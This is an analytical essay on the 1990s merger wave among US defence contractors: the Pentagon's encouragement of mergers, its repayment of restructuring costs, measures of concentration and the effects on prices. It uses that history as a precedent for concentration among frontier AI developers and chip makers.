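# The consolidation of US defence suppliers in the 1990s as a precedent for concentration in frontier AI

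## The merger wave of 1993 to 1998 and why it is compared with AI

Between 1993 and 1998, many of the largest American arms makers merged into a handful of firms. Their main customer, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025), had urged them to merge and had agreed to repay part of the cost. The episode is often cited in arguments about governments that depend on a few suppliers for something essential. The same argument now arises about AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models and even fewer sell the chips used to train them.

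### Falling budgets and a dinner

Before the bust, the defence budget grew by 40% between 1980 and 1985 under Ronald Reagan, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025). Much of American manufacturing came to depend on defence spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 21 industries that sent at least a tenth of their output to defence in 1977, and 45 in 1985.

Defence budgets began to fall in the second half of the 1980s, before the Cold War ended. From 1991 to 1996 the budget fell by more than 15%, and because that total includes pay, fuel and upkeep, it understates the cuts to new equipment, which were the deepest. Trade association figures reprinted by the National Academies show that aerospace companies' sales to the Pentagon, in constant dollars, fell from $95.6 billion in 1987 to $57.2 billion in 1993 and $47.6 billion in 1999. Four fifths of that fall had therefore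 happened by the end of 1993. The executives who came to dinner at the Pentagon that year already knew that business was bad, and they were told there that it would not return to its earlier level.

Les Aspin, Bill Clinton's first secretary of defense, hosted the dinner. Norman Augustine, who then ran the missile and aerospace firm Martin Marietta, described it on a WBUR radio programme, *The last supper* (2023). Some 20 to 25 chief executives came without knowing why they had been invited. After they ate, Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed them a chart of how many companies made each kind of equipment and how many the Pentagon could afford to keep. Augustine remembered that the chart covered sixteen kinds of equipment, and that the Pentagon could afford two companies for six of them and only one for seven. When a reporter asked him what had happened, he called it a "last supper", and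 the dinner became known by that name.

Other accounts broadly agree. Kitfield (1998), in *The End of Merger Mania*, wrote that officials expected fewer than half of the companies to survive, with no more than two suppliers in segments that had held five or six. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998) reports that Jacques Gansler, who later ran the Pentagon's weapons buying, recalled a 1993 internal study which concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one bomber maker instead of three. According to the same article, Aspin and Perry pressed their guests to consolidate further and faster but insisted that the market, not the Pentagon, would pick the survivors, a qualification that retellings tend to drop. Perry later said of failing firms, "We will stand by and watch it happen." Mergers and sell-offs had already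 been going on since 1986.

The dinner is usually dated to 21 July 1993, but Augustine, speaking thirty years later, put it in the fall, as does the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. The July date is more exact and probably more reliable. According to Brookings' *Merger Mania*, the decision to let companies bill the Pentagon for restructuring costs (the costs of closing plants and laying off staff after a merger) was also made in July 1993. If the dinner took place in the fall, that decision came before it.

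### The mergers and the count of firms

Four mergers accounted for most of the consolidation. The economists Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, selected them by value from deals between companies that had ranked among the top 30 defence contractors in 1990. Their data also give each firm's share of Pentagon contract spending, so readers can compare the partners' separate shares in 1990 with the merged firm's share in 2000.

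| Merger | Announced | Completed | Partners' combined share, 1990 | Merged firm's share, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | March 1994 | May 1994 | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | August 1994 | March 1995 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | December 1996 | August 1997 | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments | January 1997 | December 1997 | 5.8% (without Texas Instruments) | 5.0% |

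Two of the four merged firms ended the decade with a smaller share than their predecessors had together held at the start. Lockheed Martin was the exception, and its growth drove the totals. Its share doubled, in part because it and its parent companies had also bought General Electric's aerospace business, General Dynamics' fighter plant at Fort Worth, and the electronics firm Loral. In July 1997 it announced a fifth large deal, for Northrop Grumman. The Justice Department challenged the deal with the Pentagon's support. The companies abandoned it in July 1998, and the run of very large mergers ended.

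The widely quoted figure for the consolidation, a fall from 51 prime contractors to 5 during the 1990s, comes from the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). A prime contractor, or prime, contracts directly with the Pentagon for a whole system and manages the subcontractors. The five are Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics. The first four came out of the four mergers. General Dynamics instead sold its aircraft, missile and space businesses to the others while buying shipyards and a tank maker. People who count four primes usually leave out General Dynamics, as the trade press did in 1998 when it called the four merged giants the "megas".

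The figure of 5 is sound enough if it isn't taken to mean that only five firms were left. Newport News Shipbuilding, for example, was still selling to the Pentagon as an independent company in 2000. The figure of 51 is less reliable. The Pentagon's footnote refers to the final report of the Aerospace Commission, which studied the industry in 2002, but the commission wrote only of "more than 50 companies". Its chart of the mergers covers 1980 to 2001 rather than just the 1990s, and many of the names on it are divisions of larger businesses, such as IBM's federal systems unit or the missile arm of the conglomerate LTV. An exact 51 does appear in the 1998 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, but there it means the companies that had been separate fourteen years earlier and had since become part of a big five that included Litton instead of General Dynamics. Some of those 51 were major subcontractors,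 not primes. Other writers start from 1980 and get a larger number. *What's Left of the Defense Industry*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, has roughly 75 companies becoming five by 2001.

So 51 is a count of ancestors. Dozens of firms and divisions that made military equipment in the 1980s belonged to five owners by about 2000, and that is a large change. It does not follow that the Pentagon of 1990 could choose among 51 bidders for a fighter or a submarine. It never could. The counts by type of weapon in the same Department of Defense report say much more about the choice a buyer actually had:

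| Type of weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of missile and aircraft suppliers had fallen to their present levels by 1998, during the merger wave. Suppliers of ships, satellites and tracked vehicles kept declining in number afterwards, so the wave explains only part of that decline. The 2020 figure for satellite suppliers may be one too high, because it counts Hughes and Boeing separately, while the Aerospace Commission's chart shows Boeing as having already absorbed Hughes's satellite business.

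According to Carril and Duggan, the five largest contractors took 21.7% of the Pentagon's contract dollars in fiscal year 1990 and 31.3% in 2000. Their share had stayed roughly flat for nine years before it began to climb in 1994. In 1990 it took the nine largest contractors to reach the share that five held ten years later. This is a real increase, but it is far less dramatic than a fall of nine tenths in the number of firms.

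Both measures are right, because they describe different markets. The Pentagon buys fuel, building work, medical services and office supplies as well as missiles, and thousands of companies compete for that business. In the economists' data, an average product category had more than 300 suppliers, though only about 16 of them held more than 1% of it. A share of all contract dollars therefore understates concentration in weapons markets, where suppliers of other goods are no substitute. The narrow counts are the better measure of dependence on particular suppliers, while the broad share is mostly useful for showing that five companies did not take over the whole defence budget.

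### How economists measure concentration and how the Pentagon buys

Counting firms has a weakness of its own, which is that it treats a giant and a minnow alike. Economists prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 1, and N equal firms score 1/N. Take four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30$$

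In a market of four firms with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is 0.30. If the two smallest firms merge, it rises to 0.34. If the two largest merge, it rises to 0.54. Three firms remain in either case, so counting firms would not show the difference. The rise is always twice the product of the two partners' shares (2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24). One merger can therefore greatly increase concentration in a market where both partners are strong and leave it unchanged in a market where only one of them sells. Antitrust agencies usually calculate the index from percentages, which turns 0.30 into 3,000. Carril and Duggan found that, across the Pentagon's product categories, the index barely moved in most markets between 1984 and 1992, then rose substantially in many of them over the next eight years, most of all in the larger ones.

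Customers normally worry about a high index, but the Pentagon is the main or only buyer of many weapons. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and a large customer's ability to hold down prices is its buyer power. A firm that makes submarines for the US Navy can't sell them elsewhere and expects to negotiate with the Navy again, so it has some reason not to charge too much on the current contract. The Pentagon can also create competition where none seems to exist. Eleanor Spector, its director of procurement in 1998, cited the C-17 military transport, which her department had set against an aircraft that needed no new development. Gansler suggested that, in a market with one supplier, the Pentagon fund research on a successor to that supplier's product. Both threats cost money, and a supplier may reasonably doubt that the Pentagon would carry out the second.

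The type of contract determines who pays for cost overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the Pentagon pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the supplier. If the price is $100 million and the work costs $120 million, the supplier loses $20 million; if it does the work for $80 million, it keeps the difference. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers cover the same overrun and the supplier has much less reason to economise. Federal rules generally favour fixed prices, but cost-plus contracts are still used because few companies will commit to a firm price for something nobody has built before.

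The rules also require contracting officers to seek competition, with exceptions for urgency, national security, the public interest and work that only one firm can do. A contract that goes to one supplier without competition is called a sole-source award. Such awards often follow a competition held years earlier. Several firms bid to develop an aircraft, one wins, and from then on only the winner can sensibly supply the upgrades and many of the spare parts. This dependence on a supplier that would be slow, costly or impossible to replace is called lock-in, and it was common long before the mergers. In 1990 the five largest contractors won only 36% of their contracts in competition, compared with 71% for contractors as a whole. Any harm blamed on consolidation has to be measured against this already limited competition.

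### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American ones. They train and run their models on accelerators, specialised chips of which Nvidia is the largest seller. There are few frontier developers and few chip suppliers, and the government has become a customer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI companies, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. In the 1990s the Pentagon urged its suppliers to merge into fewer, larger companies. To judge the comparison, we need to know how much those mergers affected prices, new technology and the Pentagon's ability to check its suppliers' books, and whether the same effects would follow if the number of AI developers or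 chip suppliers shrank, whether or not the government encouraged it.

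## How the Pentagon encouraged mergers and whether that caused them

The Pentagon could encourage mergers by telling contractors how few of them it expected to need, repaying part of their merger costs, and supporting mergers when the government's antitrust lawyers reviewed them. The repayments drew the most anger at the time, but they probably encouraged mergers the least.

### A forecast from the main customer

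Perry could tell his dinner guests what their customer would buy in five years' time, which most companies have to guess, because his department was the customer. His chart gave them reasons to act quickly. A company that expected to lose out did best to sell while several rivals were still bidding for its factories, and one that meant to stay did best to buy before the others did. According to Mullins, Perry also recommended mergers as a way to cut overhead.

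The Pentagon cared about overhead because it often paid for it. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 million a year. If its output falls from 50 aircraft a year to 10, each aircraft's share of those costs rises from $2 million to $10 million, and on cost-based contracts the Pentagon pays the difference. Spending on tactical aircraft had fallen from $11 billion in 1985 to $3 billion in 1993, according to the Defense Science Board's *Antitrust Aspects of Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994), a report by a panel of outside advisers. The manufacturers had built their plants expecting spending to keep growing. Moving the work of two half-empty factories into one would, in principle, save the overhead of the other.

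### Repaying the costs of mergers

Contractors had long charged the Pentagon for closing plants, moving staff and laying people off when they reorganised on their own. But they could not charge these costs to "flexibly priced" contracts (cost-plus contracts and others like them) that they had taken over from another company in a merger. The Pentagon did not think it should pay more for a contract merely because the contract had changed hands. Cooper (1997) explained this reasoning to a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Industry Restructuring*, on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

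On 21 July 1993, also the date usually given for the dinner, John Deutch, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, lifted the restriction in a memorandum. A company could now charge restructuring costs to the contracts it had inherited if a contracting officer expected the merger to lower the Pentagon's total costs or preserve a critical defence capability. It still could not charge the merger's legal and consulting fees.

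The change affected only the part of restructuring costs that inherited contracts would carry. For example, a company might spend $10 million on closing a plant after a merger, with $1 million of that falling on the inherited contracts. Under the old practice, the company absorbed the $1 million. It could already spread the other $9 million over its own contracts and new ones, and the Pentagon paid its share.

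Lawrence Korb, who attacked the policy in a 1996 Brookings article, named the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes as the contractors who had pressed Perry for it. Deutch called his memorandum a clarification of existing rules and saw no need to announce it. Congress found out nine months later, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space business. The Pentagon's contract managers had warned Deutch in June 1993 that the history of the rules weighed against such payments. The aerospace companies' trade association welcomed the memorandum but called it an important change of policy and asked the Pentagon to publish it.

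Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs". The phrase caught on because companies had to project savings to get the money, and job cuts were the easiest savings to project. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997) estimated that the pay and benefits of dismissed workers made up about 48% of the savings the Pentagon had certified for four mergers. The share was 100% for one merger and 8% for another. The slogan describes the costs less well. Cooper reported that five merged companies had spent $849 million on restructuring, more than half of it on moving or disposing of buildings and equipment, and about a tenth on severance and other help for the people laid off.

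The repayments were also smaller than the debate about them suggested. By September 1996 the Pentagon had repaid $179.2 million, but its auditors attributed only $18 million of that, about a tenth, to Deutch's memorandum, and it would have paid the rest anyway. Korb had written that Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion. The Pentagon's projected share for that merger was $405.9 million, and it had paid $49.7 million by the end of 1997. Cooper cautioned that the one-tenth figure might not hold for later mergers, since it depended on each company's mix of contracts. But a tenth of the $856 million that the Pentagon expected to repay for seven mergers is about $86 million, and Korb valued the military mergers of 1993 alone at $14.2 billion. Sums this small can hardly have decided whether a large merger went ahead, though they may have reassured directors that their main customer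 approved.

Congress left the payments in place but attached conditions to them. A 1994 law barred the Pentagon from repaying restructuring costs until a senior Pentagon official had certified, from audited cost data, that the projected savings should lower the Pentagon's overall costs. Companies had to record their restructuring costs separately and submit a proposal to the Pentagon's auditors. Once the savings were certified, they could start billing, generally over five years. In 1996 Congress tightened the test for mergers that took place after 30 September of that year, requiring projected savings of at least twice the costs. If the secretary of defense determined that a merger would preserve a critical capability, the savings only had to exceed the costs. Congress made this rule permanent in 1997.

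The stricter test, a two-to-one ratio of savings to costs, came late, and none of the seven mergers in GAO's December report, *Defense Industry* (1998), had to meet it. Most of them, including Northrop's purchase of Grumman and the merger of Lockheed with Martin Marietta, fell under the 1994 conditions alone. Most would have met the ratio easily. On the Pentagon's projections, only Martin Marietta's purchase of General Electric's aerospace business would have failed, narrowly, with expected savings of $305.4 million against costs of $156.3 million. Both tests relied on forecasts, and GAO found no reliable way to trace the forecast savings into the prices of particular contracts.

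### The Pentagon's voice in merger review

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department review mergers, and either can ask a court to stop one that may substantially lessen competition. The Pentagon can advise these agencies but does not decide whether to challenge a merger. Before 1994 it seldom gave them a clear opinion, and its officials sometimes contradicted one another in court.

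In 1992 the FTC sued to stop the ammunition maker Alliant Techsystems from buying Olin's ordnance business. The Army was about to hold a final competition that would cut its suppliers of 120mm tank ammunition from two to one, and the purchase would have given Alliant the monopoly without having to compete for it. The Army officially took no position, although one assistant secretary strongly supported the deal while conceding that he knew nothing about the ammunition programme. A Pentagon auditor testified that audits and cost controls were a poor substitute for competition. The judge found that the deal could add 5% to 23% to the cost of the contract, or $25 million to $115 million, and blocked it.

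Deutch and the Pentagon's general counsel asked the Defense Science Board how to do better. Its task force, led by the antitrust lawyer Robert Pitofsky, reported in April 1994. It recommended that defence mergers get no exemption from antitrust law and that the antitrust agencies keep the final decision. It wanted the Pentagon to appoint a coordinator, support its opinions on mergers with figures, and tell the agencies early about any merger it believed essential to national security. The task force predicted that the agencies would give such opinions significant weight.

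The antitrust agencies had good reasons to listen to the Pentagon, because it knew things they could not easily find out. Past sales are a less reliable guide to a company's strength in defence than in most industries. A missile maker at the end of a production run may have a large share of past sales but little chance of winning another order, while a company with no sales may be the favourite for the next design. Only the Pentagon could say which companies it would invite to bid, or whether it meant to buy that kind of missile again. Kovacic and Smallwood (1994), in *Competition Policy, Rivalries, and Defense Industry Consolidation*, thought that conventional merger analysis could not answer such questions. The task force thought the ordinary guidelines were flexible enough, and the Federal Trade Commission (1997) later cited its conclusion when explaining why it applied them to defence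 as well. The two positions differ little in practice, since both gave more weight to a company's ability to compete in future than to its past sales.

The task force was much warier of mergers than its sponsors' reputation suggests. It advised that if the last two companies in a market wanted to merge, the Pentagon should almost always make them compete for the remaining work first. It cited a merger between two makers of night-vision tubes that a court stopped in 1989, shortly before the Pentagon placed its last big order for one type of tube. The companies bid against each other, the Pentagon saved an estimated $23 million, and the FTC then let them merge.

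The effect of the Pentagon's new say in merger reviews is harder to establish, because the antitrust agencies had rarely challenged defence mergers before. They had brought or joined only four court cases against such mergers, and won all four. At least 300 deals had gone through unchallenged in the previous fifteen years, including Martin Marietta's purchase of General Electric's aerospace business and Lockheed's purchase of General Dynamics' fighter plant. The mergers of 1994 to 1997 were larger and might have met more resistance. Mullins suspects that the Pentagon's encouragement helped some of them avoid challenges they deserved, but she does not name one that the agencies would otherwise have stopped.

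### The end of encouragement, and merger control since

The Pentagon's support ended in 1998, when it backed the Justice Department's challenge to the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The complaint alleged significant effects on prices, but Constance Robinson, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 1999 that the main reason for the challenge had been the likely loss of innovation (Kovacic 2020, *Competition Policy Retrospective*).

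By then the industry was more concentrated than at any time in fifty years, according to GAO's April 1998 report *Defense Industry*. Greenfield and Brady (2008), in *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions*, date the end of the repayments to 1998. They probably mean the end of the policy rather than the last payment, because the Pentagon certified costs for two more mergers that October and companies normally recovered such costs over several years. They also wonder whether the Pentagon's policy on mergers changed at all. The Pentagon had said that it would support mergers as long as they made sense, and perhaps by 1998 they no longer did. But its internal study of 1993 had concluded that two makers of fighters would be enough, and in 1998 it objected to a merger while three companies were still building military aircraft. It seems to have become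 more cautious in those five years.

In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies that launched medium and heavy national security satellites, proposed to combine their rocket businesses as the United Launch Alliance. The FTC concluded that the venture would be a monopoly and would probably harm competition. The Pentagon recommended approval, mainly because it expected a single team to launch more reliably than two. The FTC cleared the venture in 2006 by five votes to none, with restrictions on how it could treat other satellite makers and launch companies. Kovacic, one of the five commissioners, calls the Pentagon's recommendation "the decisive factor". Another commissioner wrote that she had voted reluctantly, to give the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt. Before the vote, Pentagon and NASA officials told the commissioners orally that they would try to help new launch companies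 qualify, but the FTC did not write these assurances into the settlement.

More recent decisions have often concerned mergers between companies and their suppliers rather than between direct rivals. The 1994 task force had set such mergers aside as less likely to cause trouble. In 2018 the government let Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, one of two large makers of solid rocket motors. Boeing later withdrew from the competition to replace the Minuteman III nuclear missile, reportedly in part because its design relied on Orbital ATK for its motor. That left Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. Clark (2022) gives this example in *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. She generally opposes blocking mergers, arguing that large companies survive unpredictable defence budgets better than small ones, but she grants that this merger seems to have reduced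 competition.

Raytheon merged with United Technologies in 2020. Analysts quoted in POGO's *The Incredibly Shrinking Defense Industry* had expected the government to approve the deal but make the companies sell some overlapping businesses. Lockheed Martin then tried to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, one of the two large makers of rocket motors, for $4.4 billion. The FTC sued in January 2022, arguing that Lockheed could use its control of the last independent supplier to cut off rival missile makers, and Lockheed dropped the deal in February. SpaceNews reported that the FTC blacked out the Pentagon's opinion of the deal in the public version of its complaint, so that opinion remains unknown. In a report on competition published on 15 February, the Pentagon promised stricter oversight of mergers.

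### Whether the policy caused the mergers

Some of the mergers happened before the 1993 policy, so it cannot explain them. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992 without any promise that the Pentagon would repay the resulting costs, and the Pentagon under George H. W. Bush refused to repay $112 million of them. After the policy changed, the Pentagon began to repay Hughes. By August 1997 it had paid $121.4 million, the largest repayment for any of the seven mergers GAO studied.

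The Pentagon had already given this warning in 1992, when Donald Yockey, Deutch's predecessor, told a group of defence executives that production would fall and that mergers were inevitable. "Don't expect the DoD to choose the winners or losers," he said. Mullins regards this as essentially the message that Perry delivered a year later. Perry went further, though, by recommending mergers. Bush's defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thought the government had no need to get involved, while Clinton's officials believed they had to step in to preserve important skills and research.

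Even the policy's critics doubted that it had caused the mergers. Korb pointed out that Northrop and Martin Marietta had bid against each other for Grumman until the premium reached nearly 40%. He argued that such keen buyers did not need a subsidy, and that some of the public money would end up with the sellers' shareholders. This is a good argument against spending taxpayers' money on the repayments, but it also weakens the case for blaming them for the concentration that followed, so critics cannot consistently make both complaints.

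The Pentagon claimed only to have made mergers happen sooner. In July 1994 the deputy secretary of defense testified that companies already had strong incentives to merge and that the open question was whether they would restructure sooner or later. In January 1997 the under secretary for acquisition estimated that the policy sped up restructuring by a year or two. If he was right, the payments produced only one or two years of savings, not the five that the Pentagon allowed companies to count. Officials had an interest in presenting the policy as cheap and useful, but they had no obvious reason to understate its influence.

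The pace of mergers fits their account. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large mergers and acquisitions in the sixteen months from August 1992 to December 1993, and five more in the first seven months of 1994. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, although with only nine deals, a few more or fewer would change the comparison.

Mullins also cites a much larger, earlier decline. A 1989 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. Defence budgets rose for most of that period and Perry had not yet encouraged mergers, so neither budget cuts nor Perry can have been responsible. Mullins blames foreign competition and the weakness of American manufacturing. The decline shows how fragile the industry already was, but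 it does little to explain the later mergers of the largest contractors. Most of the lost companies made components such as valves, where the number of suppliers fell from 1,310 to 420. Although about two thirds of all suppliers disappeared, the five largest contractors' share of contract money stayed roughly flat.

The economists Greenfield and Brady modelled the four largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract money in each year from 1962 to 2006. They used the previous year's share, the previous year's defence budget, the number of mergers in the whole American economy, a long-term trend and a variable for Pentagon policy, set to 1 for 1993 to 1997 and 0 for all other years. A smaller defence budget and more mergers in the wider economy were each associated with higher concentration, though the evidence for both was modest. The policy variable had no statistically significant effect.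 Greenfield and Brady concluded that "hard dollars may be more important than proclamations".

The model's best estimate is that the policy added 0.8 of a percentage point to the four firms' share in each year it was in force. Because each year's share also depends on the previous year's, the effect would build up to almost 2 points by 1997. The margin of error around that total runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 6. The share actually rose by 5 points between 1990 and 1996, from 18.5% to 23.6%, so the data are consistent with the policy having had no effect or having caused the whole increase. The choice of years makes the result harder to interpret, because Boeing and Raytheon completed their mergers in August and December 1997 and most of the effect on the contract figures came later. The four firms' share reached 28.1% in 1999, by which time the model treats the policy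 as over.

A second study, *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (Brady and Greenfield, 2010), looked for structural breaks, the points at which a series of figures starts to behave differently. It found breaks in the defence data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, at roughly the same times as changes in the rest of the economy. Brady and Greenfield took this as evidence that economy-wide forces drove the mergers, largely independently of the Pentagon's policy. *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation* (Hensel, 2007) had reached a similar view after finding that defence mergers between 1992 and 2004 rose and fell more closely with mergers in general than with Pentagon spending. Hensel (2010) attributed the merger wave less to the end of the Cold War than to a strong economy and lively financial markets.

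These studies make it unlikely that defence contractors merged only for reasons specific to their industry. Banks and telephone companies were merging at the same time, without encouragement from the Pentagon. But the merger boom, the budget cuts and the new policy overlapped in the mid-1990s, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. The number of deals is also a poor guide to the few that mattered, because it gives the purchase of a small electronics firm the same weight as Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas. Greenfield and Brady found almost no relation between the number of aerospace and defence mergers in a year and their total value, although they had no prices for more than half of the deals.

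The best statistical evidence that the policy mattered is the timing of the rise in concentration. Carril and Duggan found that the five largest contractors' share began to rise in 1994, the first full year after the dinner and the memorandum. Contractors had by then been losing Pentagon sales for several years without any such rise, so falling demand alone does not explain the timing. But other things changed at about the same time. Clinton's first full budget cut defence spending by almost 8% in real terms, and the wider merger boom was gathering speed. Carril and Duggan studied how the mergers affected procurement and did not try to explain why they happened. Their data date the rise accurately but cannot attribute it to one cause, because no similar industry went through the same cuts and merger boom without government encouragement.

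Mullins concludes that the policy sped up consolidation that was already under way. She wants to correct the story that one dinner ruined the industry, because she thinks it distracts from older problems, including the government's loss of experienced buyers. Her reading fits most of the evidence, including the mergers of 1992, the faster pace in 1994 and what the Pentagon's own officials said they were doing.

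Speeding up a merger can still do harm. The two makers of night-vision tubes eventually became one company, but the Pentagon saved $23 million because they merged after the bidding rather than before. The policy's influence on antitrust review must also have affected more than timing. A repayment may bring a merger forward by a year, but if the Pentagon's support saves a merger that the agencies would have stopped, the industry changes permanently. The launch venture of 2006 shows that the Pentagon's support could get a monopoly approved, and in 1998 its opposition helped to stop the largest contractor from growing further. It probably had similar influence between 1994 and 1997, when it chose to let the large mergers through. A government that worries about depending on a few AI developers should therefore examine its decisions not to object to mergers as well as its subsidies, because those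 decisions may matter more, even though they cost nothing at the time.

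## Effects on prices and contract terms

Pentagon officials had argued that mergers would make weapons cheaper. By the late 1990s, they expected seven mergers to save the department $4.12 billion between 1993 and 2000. The department would repay $856 million in restructuring costs, leaving net savings of about $3.3 billion. In December 1998, in its last report on the subject, GAO recorded the Pentagon's estimate that it had already saved $2.1 billion of that net amount. Lockheed's merger with Martin Marietta accounted for almost two thirds of both the $4.12 billion and the $2.1 billion.

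Although these sums are large compared with the repayments, they are small compared with the budget. When GAO went through the figures in April 1998, Cooper pointed out that the Pentagon's research and procurement budgets for the same years came to more than $658 billion. The total net gain was therefore about half of one per cent of those budgets, which would be hard to detect in the prices of particular weapons even if all of it were genuine.

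### What the savings consisted of

The companies' accounts did not record these savings. Cooper had explained in 1997 that they were mostly costs a company expected to avoid in future. A company calculated them by comparing what it planned to spend after the merger with what it thought it would otherwise have spent. Nobody could observe the second amount, and the Pentagon let companies choose how to estimate it. One company worked out the savings on eight contracts and applied the result to more than a thousand others. Another method was to multiply the average annual pay and benefits of dismissed employees by up to five years.

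GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) examined ten business units and found that restructuring had cut their projected operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. When Hughes bought CAE-Link, a maker of flight simulators, it closed most of CAE-Link's site in Binghamton, New York. The two units had spent $195.3 million in the year before. Hughes projected costs of $161.9 million for the first year after the change and about $150.8 million for each of the next four, and reported a five-year saving of about $212 million. GAO confirmed that the lower costs had entered the rates Hughes used to price its contracts. But the saving is calculated as if two separate companies would have kept spending $195.3 million a year while their market shrank, and they might well have cut back anyway.

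Some of the savings came at other people's expense. Martin Marietta saved $101 million at its electronics and missiles unit, in part by winning concessions on property taxes, wages and utility charges. These concessions lowered the Pentagon's bill without making missile production more efficient.

The largest doubts concerned Lockheed Martin. Its missiles and space unit attributed the loss of 1,153 support jobs in 1995 to the merger. But before the merger, Lockheed had forecast that the unit would lose 849 jobs of all kinds that year. Support staff made up 57% of those who left, so GAO estimated that about 486 of the support jobs would have been lost without the merger. At the company's average pay rates, Lockheed Martin might therefore have overstated its savings by $170 million.

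A further $489 million in savings at one Lockheed Martin site came from adopting better business practices. Company officials conceded that they could have made some of these improvements without a merger, but thought the merger had helped them overcome internal resistance. When the antitrust agencies weigh the benefits of a merger, they count only savings that the companies are unlikely to achieve without it. The Pentagon's auditors had no such rule, and they told GAO that this kept them from questioning more of the company's claims. GAO recommended that the Pentagon add one. The Pentagon replied that there is usually no reason to argue over the source of savings when they far exceed costs, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

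Even without the $170 million and the $489 million, projected savings would be about four times the repayments, so the Pentagon's argument was reasonable for deciding whether to repay a company. But a saving that two independent companies would have made anyway is no reason to let them merge, so judging whether mergers make weapons cheaper requires knowing where the savings came from.

### Why GAO could not find the savings in prices

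Congress had asked GAO to measure how restructuring affected the prices of a sample of contracts, and GAO concluded that no method could do this precisely. The TOW anti-tank missile shows the difficulty. Hughes sold the Army 12,600 of these missiles at an average of $16,800 each before it absorbed General Dynamics' missile business, and 8,758 at $15,677 each in 1993, after it had restructured. The price fell by almost 7% even though the order shrank by 30%, and smaller orders normally raise the unit price. In 1994 the price rose to $19,498, 16% above the pre-merger average, because materials and a subcontract for the missile's armament had become more expensive. The merger's apparent effect on price therefore depends on which year is compared with the pre-merger average.

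It is also unclear what the B-2 bomber and the Titan rocket would have cost if their makers had not merged. Northrop Grumman's merger lowered the general overhead rate on the B-2 by about 1% compared with what it would have been, but the rate still rose a great deal between 1993 and 1996 because the Pentagon planned to buy fewer B-2s. Lockheed Martin said it saved $223 million on three Titan contracts, around 4% to 6% of the remaining cost, by moving production of three rockets to one site in Denver. The Air Force agreed that the move had helped but could not say by how much, since it was also buying fewer rockets and changing its purchasing rules.

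GAO found one clear price reduction. United Defense, which FMC and Harsco had formed from their combat-vehicle businesses, had a $48.5 million fixed-price contract to supply self-propelled howitzers to a foreign buyer through the Pentagon. The contracting officer had included a reopener clause, which allowed the Pentagon to lower the price, but not raise it, once the company had calculated the effect of its restructuring separately from other changes. The price fell by $1.8 million, or nearly 4%.

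The Pentagon and its contractors agree in advance on overhead rates, called forward pricing rates, and use them to price new contracts, so overhead savings from a merger reach the buyer only after the rates are revised. GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) found that this took an average of 21 months from the announcement of a merger, and in one case three years. Some companies merged again before they had finished updating their rates for the previous merger. Before the rates were updated, the Pentagon awarded the business units in the study more than 600 fixed-price contracts and contract modifications, worth about $3.9 billion, without competition. The suppliers kept any savings that these prices did not reflect. They could identify only 12 contracts with a reopener clause, which allows the price to be renegotiated to account for savings.

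The Pentagon's auditors had repeatedly recommended clauses that would let it claim savings from suppliers' mergers. Contracting officers told GAO that they preferred contracts with no unsettled terms and did not want the work of renegotiating. Suppliers also resisted. In 1997 a company that had just gone through two mergers refused a clause the Pentagon proposed, saying that the regulations did not require it. The regulations did require a clause that removed restructuring costs from the price if the Pentagon failed to certify the merger's savings, but they let each officer decide whether to include a clause claiming those savings. After GAO's report the Pentagon agreed to make officers consider such a clause, but not to make them use one or explain why they hadn't.

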